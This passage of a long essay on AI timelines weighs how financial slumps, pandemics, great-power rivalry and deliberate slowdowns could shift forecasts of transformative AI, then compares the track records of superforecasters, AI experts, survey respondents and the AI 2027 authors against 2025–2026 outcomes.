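Even that increase could mean slower progress. If computation per dollar improves by 27% a year, the long-run rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, 28% more spending buys about 1.6 times as much new computing power as the year before. The recent trend in chip sales was about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power purchases would therefore double about half as often as before, and so would horizons in Whitfill and his co-authors' model. This estimate is rough because capital spending includes buildings and other equipment, and chips may improve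 faster than 27% a year.

Governments might also rescue the industry, since political support can stop a panic even though it can't make AI profitable. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back. In Romm, Ember and Smith's *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*, a critic of monopolies says the administration has come to see Nvidia as "too big to fail".

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not list a slump confined to AI separately. If, for illustration, such a slump had a 20% chance of derailing transformative AGI, their total would fall from 0.40% to 0.32%. A slump would matter more to the AI Futures Project's dates if it came in 2027, though companies would still have their existing chips.

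### Pandemics

COVID-19 gives some evidence that a pandemic of its size need not slow AI progress. It killed millions of people and left many industries short of chips from 2020 to 2022. But the trends that Whitfill and his co-authors studied, in time horizons and in OpenAI's computing power, continued at about the same rate through those years.

The next pandemic could be much worse than COVID-19. The Spanish flu killed about ten times as large a share of humanity as COVID-19 had when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. A disease that kept technicians out of chip factories for years would hinder AI development far more than one that made programmers work from home. Deliberate attacks might also target the few places where AI researchers and chipmakers work.

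In the Forecasting Research Institute's May–June 2026 survey, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that a catastrophe by 2100 will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for an AI-related one. Catastrophes of that size unrelated to AI therefore probably contribute little to the panel's late dates for AGI. Smaller disasters could still delay AI by years and might contribute more.

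### Could rivalry speed AI up?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a war effort to take chips and researchers away from AGI. But a government might put more of both into AI if it thought AI would decide the war. It could take computing power from film recommendations and advertising, waive planning rules for power stations, and order rival companies to share their methods.

Fear of a rival already affects policy in peacetime. Trump supported Jensen Huang partly because he feared that a Chinese firm might hire Huang and leave the United States behind in AI, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026). This case concerned only one company's leadership, but the same fear could persuade a president to pay for data centres when private investors would not.

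The delay formula can include this possibility. If there is a chance a that rivalry brings arrival forward by e years, then

P(Y) = (1 − q − a)F(Y) + qF(Y − d) + aF(Y + e)

If Ben and Dev allow for a 15% chance of a three-year acceleration as well as the 30% chance of a five-year delay, Ben's forecast for 2043 rises from 29% to about 30%, and Dev's rises from 56% to 59%. Both increases are smaller than the drops caused by the chance of delay.

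Sanders's guess of 3% by 2053 would put the chance by 2048 at about 1.7%. If a crisis had a 20% chance of making everything happen five years earlier, the 0.4% chance by 2043 would rise to about 0.7%.

Rivalry could speed up AI through a race, then slow it down if the race starts a war. McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, estimate that an invasion of Taiwan would raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 by about 1.5 percentage points, with 0.9 points from nuclear weapons and 0.6 from AI and biological threats. They evidently don't expect a war over Taiwan to simply remove the danger from AI by stopping its development.

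### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies and governments could also slow AI down on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. AI and chip shares fell around the world, but chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). The report attributes the recovery to the success of a new AI assistant from Meta, but investors may have doubted that the companies would slow down.

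In November OpenAI released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. It also published data on how its models' ability to predict text improved during the first stage of training, called on other companies to do the same, and suggested using the figures to pace development. Zvi mentions both the releases and the data in the late-November news review on his blog, thezvi.

A common measure would help companies check whether rivals were keeping an agreement, but it doesn't set a limit. A company could also keep the measured figure steady while improving its models in later stages of training. If one company pauses for a month while the others continue, another may take the lead, but the date of transformative AI hardly changes. Nearly all the leading companies, including those in China, would have to slow down together to delay that date by a year.

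Lifland and his co-authors call for something similar, an industry-wide pause or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. They also give their forecast of a SAR in 2027 as a reason to try to prevent it.

A slowdown would change some forecasts more than others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments impose one that delays transformative AI by two years. Clara's chance of arrival before 2031 would fall from 60% to 40%, while Ben's chance before 2043 would fall only from 32% to 30%. People who expect transformative AI soon therefore have the most reason to include a slowdown in their forecasts.

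The US government was not planning a general AI slowdown in early December 2026. Romm and his co-authors describe Trump's approach as largely hands-off, and say he presents AI as a struggle between superpowers for economic and military supremacy. But his government has restricted particular models. On June 12 it used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

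That order did not meet LEAP's definition of a restricted release, because the models were already on sale. The panel's experts gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. Those who expected early action pointed to powers that the EU's AI Act would give regulators from August 2026.

A restriction on release is much milder than the derailment Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind, because the company could keep using the model for its own research. But losing the sales could make the next model harder to pay for.

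Resistance to data centres could have a more direct effect on computing power. JM Financial counted 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the November elections as favouring restrictions. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and The National reports that many of the new members promised to oppose data centres. Companies can often build in another state or country, so local bans may raise costs more than they reduce total computing power. A national limit would be harder to avoid, but it would have to get past a president who strongly supports construction.

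An accident could change this quickly. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. Assuming such an event occurs by then, they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, which implies overall chances of about 16% and 31%. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

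Some panelists thought such warnings would lead governments to protect the public before anything much worse happened. If so, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% for regulation and 10% for AI-caused delay partly cover the same futures. The chance of avoiding both would then be between 70% and the 63% they get by multiplying the chances of avoiding each.

An accident in 2027 that led to a long pause would prevent a SAR from arriving that year. This would not show that Lifland and his co-authors were wrong, because their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. One would have to judge the forecast by what AI could already do when the pause began, not by its date alone.

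## The forecasters' records so far

It's too early to score forecasts of AGI by 2050, or even of a SAR in 2027, which is next year. But many of the people who made these forecasts have also forecast test scores, revenue and scientific results, and some of those outcomes are now known. If one group had been much more accurate than the others, that might be a reason to trust its forecasts for later years too.

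### The tournament of 2022

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in XPT had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and AI specialists had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three rows of the table cover language models' scores on competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY).

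| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. All four results had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as a single surprise, the average probabilities (24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters) favour the experts' view of AI by about 2.5 to 1. The odds would be about 65 to 1, the product of the ratios between the two columns, only if the four results were independent.

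Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts' greater optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate elsewhere. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

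Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This is mildly encouraging for the AI Futures Project, which relies on trends, though the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

An earlier contest had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from several groups. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the superforecasters underestimated progress most. The machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best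 calibrated.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. Half of the 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the respondents' median forecasts of test scores were mostly close, with errors in both directions, but that they expected only about half the revenue AI companies earned.

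In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from a wider range of people in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

The table combines figures from Todd, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems, Cybench tests hacking, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming.

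| Who forecast | What, and for when | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest readers | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest readers | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest readers | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest readers | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
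| LEAP experts | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd alone | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

Some of these results are less dramatic than they look. The 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro came from one model solving five of 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together had solved three. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because he used a different set of problems.

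The two FrontierMath scores aren't directly comparable either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the test's problems. Part of the jump from 40% to 94% may therefore come from the corrections.

Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't hold for every question. According to Forecasting Research Institute figures, the median superforecaster expected a time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, slightly more than the median expert did. Even with such details corrected, most of the errors were in the same direction.

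Todd's own forecasts of test scores were also too low, and he gives two reasons. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, which can mislead when scores are low. Going from 10% to 20% may take no more progress than going from 2% to 4%, but someone who had just seen a two-point gain could easily expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

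### A famous problem, 28 years early

The largest apparent error is in mathematics. Todd reports that the AI researchers who answered ESPAI in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

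Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and Todd thinks validation could take several years. The forecast may look far too late even if the proof fails, because OpenAI also claimed in October that its AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians have to check those solutions too, but it would be surprising if none of the solutions to important problems were correct.

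LEAP's experts were also too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. The ESPAI researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2054, which is about 4% by September 2026 if the yearly chance is again constant.

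ESPAI asks about many milestones, so a few should arrive surprisingly early even if the forecasts are good. But the researchers who expected a famous proof in 2054 also expected HLMI in 2042. HLMI would do every task better than people, including solving any problem that mathematicians can, so the two medians are hard to reconcile. The mistake is a reason to doubt the survey's method as well as its view of mathematics.

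Forecasters have also misjudged when AI would match them at forecasting. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Less than a year later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own test.

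The results of another contest are slightly more compatible with Silver's view. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by too little to rule out luck. Four of the professionals did better than every individual AI.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many predictions that were specific enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

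| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | It reached that value by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for time horizons also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical fast run of their original model, but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

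At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters estimated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own forecasts had moved later during 2025, but they moved them earlier again two months after publishing the grades.

The scenario has looked more accurate since then. Todd, citing the scenario's August update, puts progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. A forecaster who had permanently slowed their predictions to match the February grade would have been expecting too little progress within months.

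Kokotajlo's record goes back to 2021, when he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says it got nearly everything right, though he isn't a neutral judge because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some developments came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024. The rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen. Still, few other people wrote down anything so detailed five years ahead.

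### Forecasts that came too early

Optimistic forecasts about AI have a long history of being wrong. In 1958 two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

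Recent predictions have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known ones and had settled five by September. It counts only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. The four failures are

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
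- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so the 20% success rate among them doesn't measure how often company leaders are right in general. Todd, who judges the leaders less harshly, thinks it would have been reasonable to assume that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. If the same rule held over longer periods, something promised in two years would take two to six years. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be another test. Redwood Research gave it around a 6% chance of coming true.

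*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives the essay more mixed grades, rating three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

Counting only the failed forecasts of early arrival would be unfair. A forecast of AGI next year can be wrong within that year, while one for 2050 can't miss its date until then unless AGI comes first. Forecasts of early arrival will therefore have the worse record until one of them is correct.

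### A quiet economy

Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This does little to favour people who expect slow change, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, because those who expect faster change also predicted a normal economy in 2026. Todd gave AGI a significant chance by 2030 but expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". In *AI 2027*, most of the economy is automated only around 2029.

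Other real-world forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others. AI Digest's readers expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Todd says most forecasters expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by then, and the figure was 5.7%.

Revenue has surprised forecasters most consistently. In the AI Digest survey, people could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified. People pay for AI because they find it useful, so this is evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI's usefulness as well as its test scores. But even $100 billion in revenue is small compared with a world economy of over $100 trillion, so it isn't evidence of explosive growth.

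### From two years to thirty

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy about the first few years and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. This is only indirect evidence about AGI dates, because the estimates were of risk. A weak correlation is also likely when the groups differ so little in accuracy and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices counts as much as skill at forecasting AI.

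In the AI Digest survey, which is more directly relevant, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at forecasting test scores. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Lifland, who ran part of the survey, wrote in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the respondents' overall accuracy "would naively indicate" that HLMI was on track for 2030. That conclusion is naive because the respondents who expected HLMI later forecast the scores about as well.

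A forecast of AGI often has two parts. If T is the time until AI passes the hardest available tests, and L is the further time until it can do the work that matters, then

wait for AGI = T + L

A forecaster's record on benchmarks is evidence about when AI will pass the tests (T), but not about how long AGI will take after that (L). Two people who both expect AI to pass the tests in 2028 would get identical scores for their benchmark forecasts, even if one expects AGI in 2029 and the other in 2048. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores mean.

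A little evidence about L now comes from mathematics. Todd had expected a gap between AI solving very hard problems with known answers and AI having new ideas, but in mathematics AI did both at almost the same time. The gap could still be much longer in jobs with slow feedback.

Superforecasters' proven advantage also covers a much shorter period than these forecasts. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. By comparison, 2050 is more than 8,000 days away.

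The XPT will provide another test in 2030, when its organisers check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists gave it 9%. If he says yes, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but a no would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters, since it would favour them by only 99 to 91.

The record so far justifies moving the panels' dates somewhat earlier, because the panels have repeatedly overestimated how long AI will take to pass the tests. How much earlier depends on how long it takes AI to become transformative after passing them. Someone might start from LEAP's date of 2050 and think that half of the 24-year wait is for AI to pass the tests. If that half takes only half as long as the panel expects, her date moves to 2044. If she thinks the tests account for nearly all of the wait, the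 same halving moves her date to about 2038.
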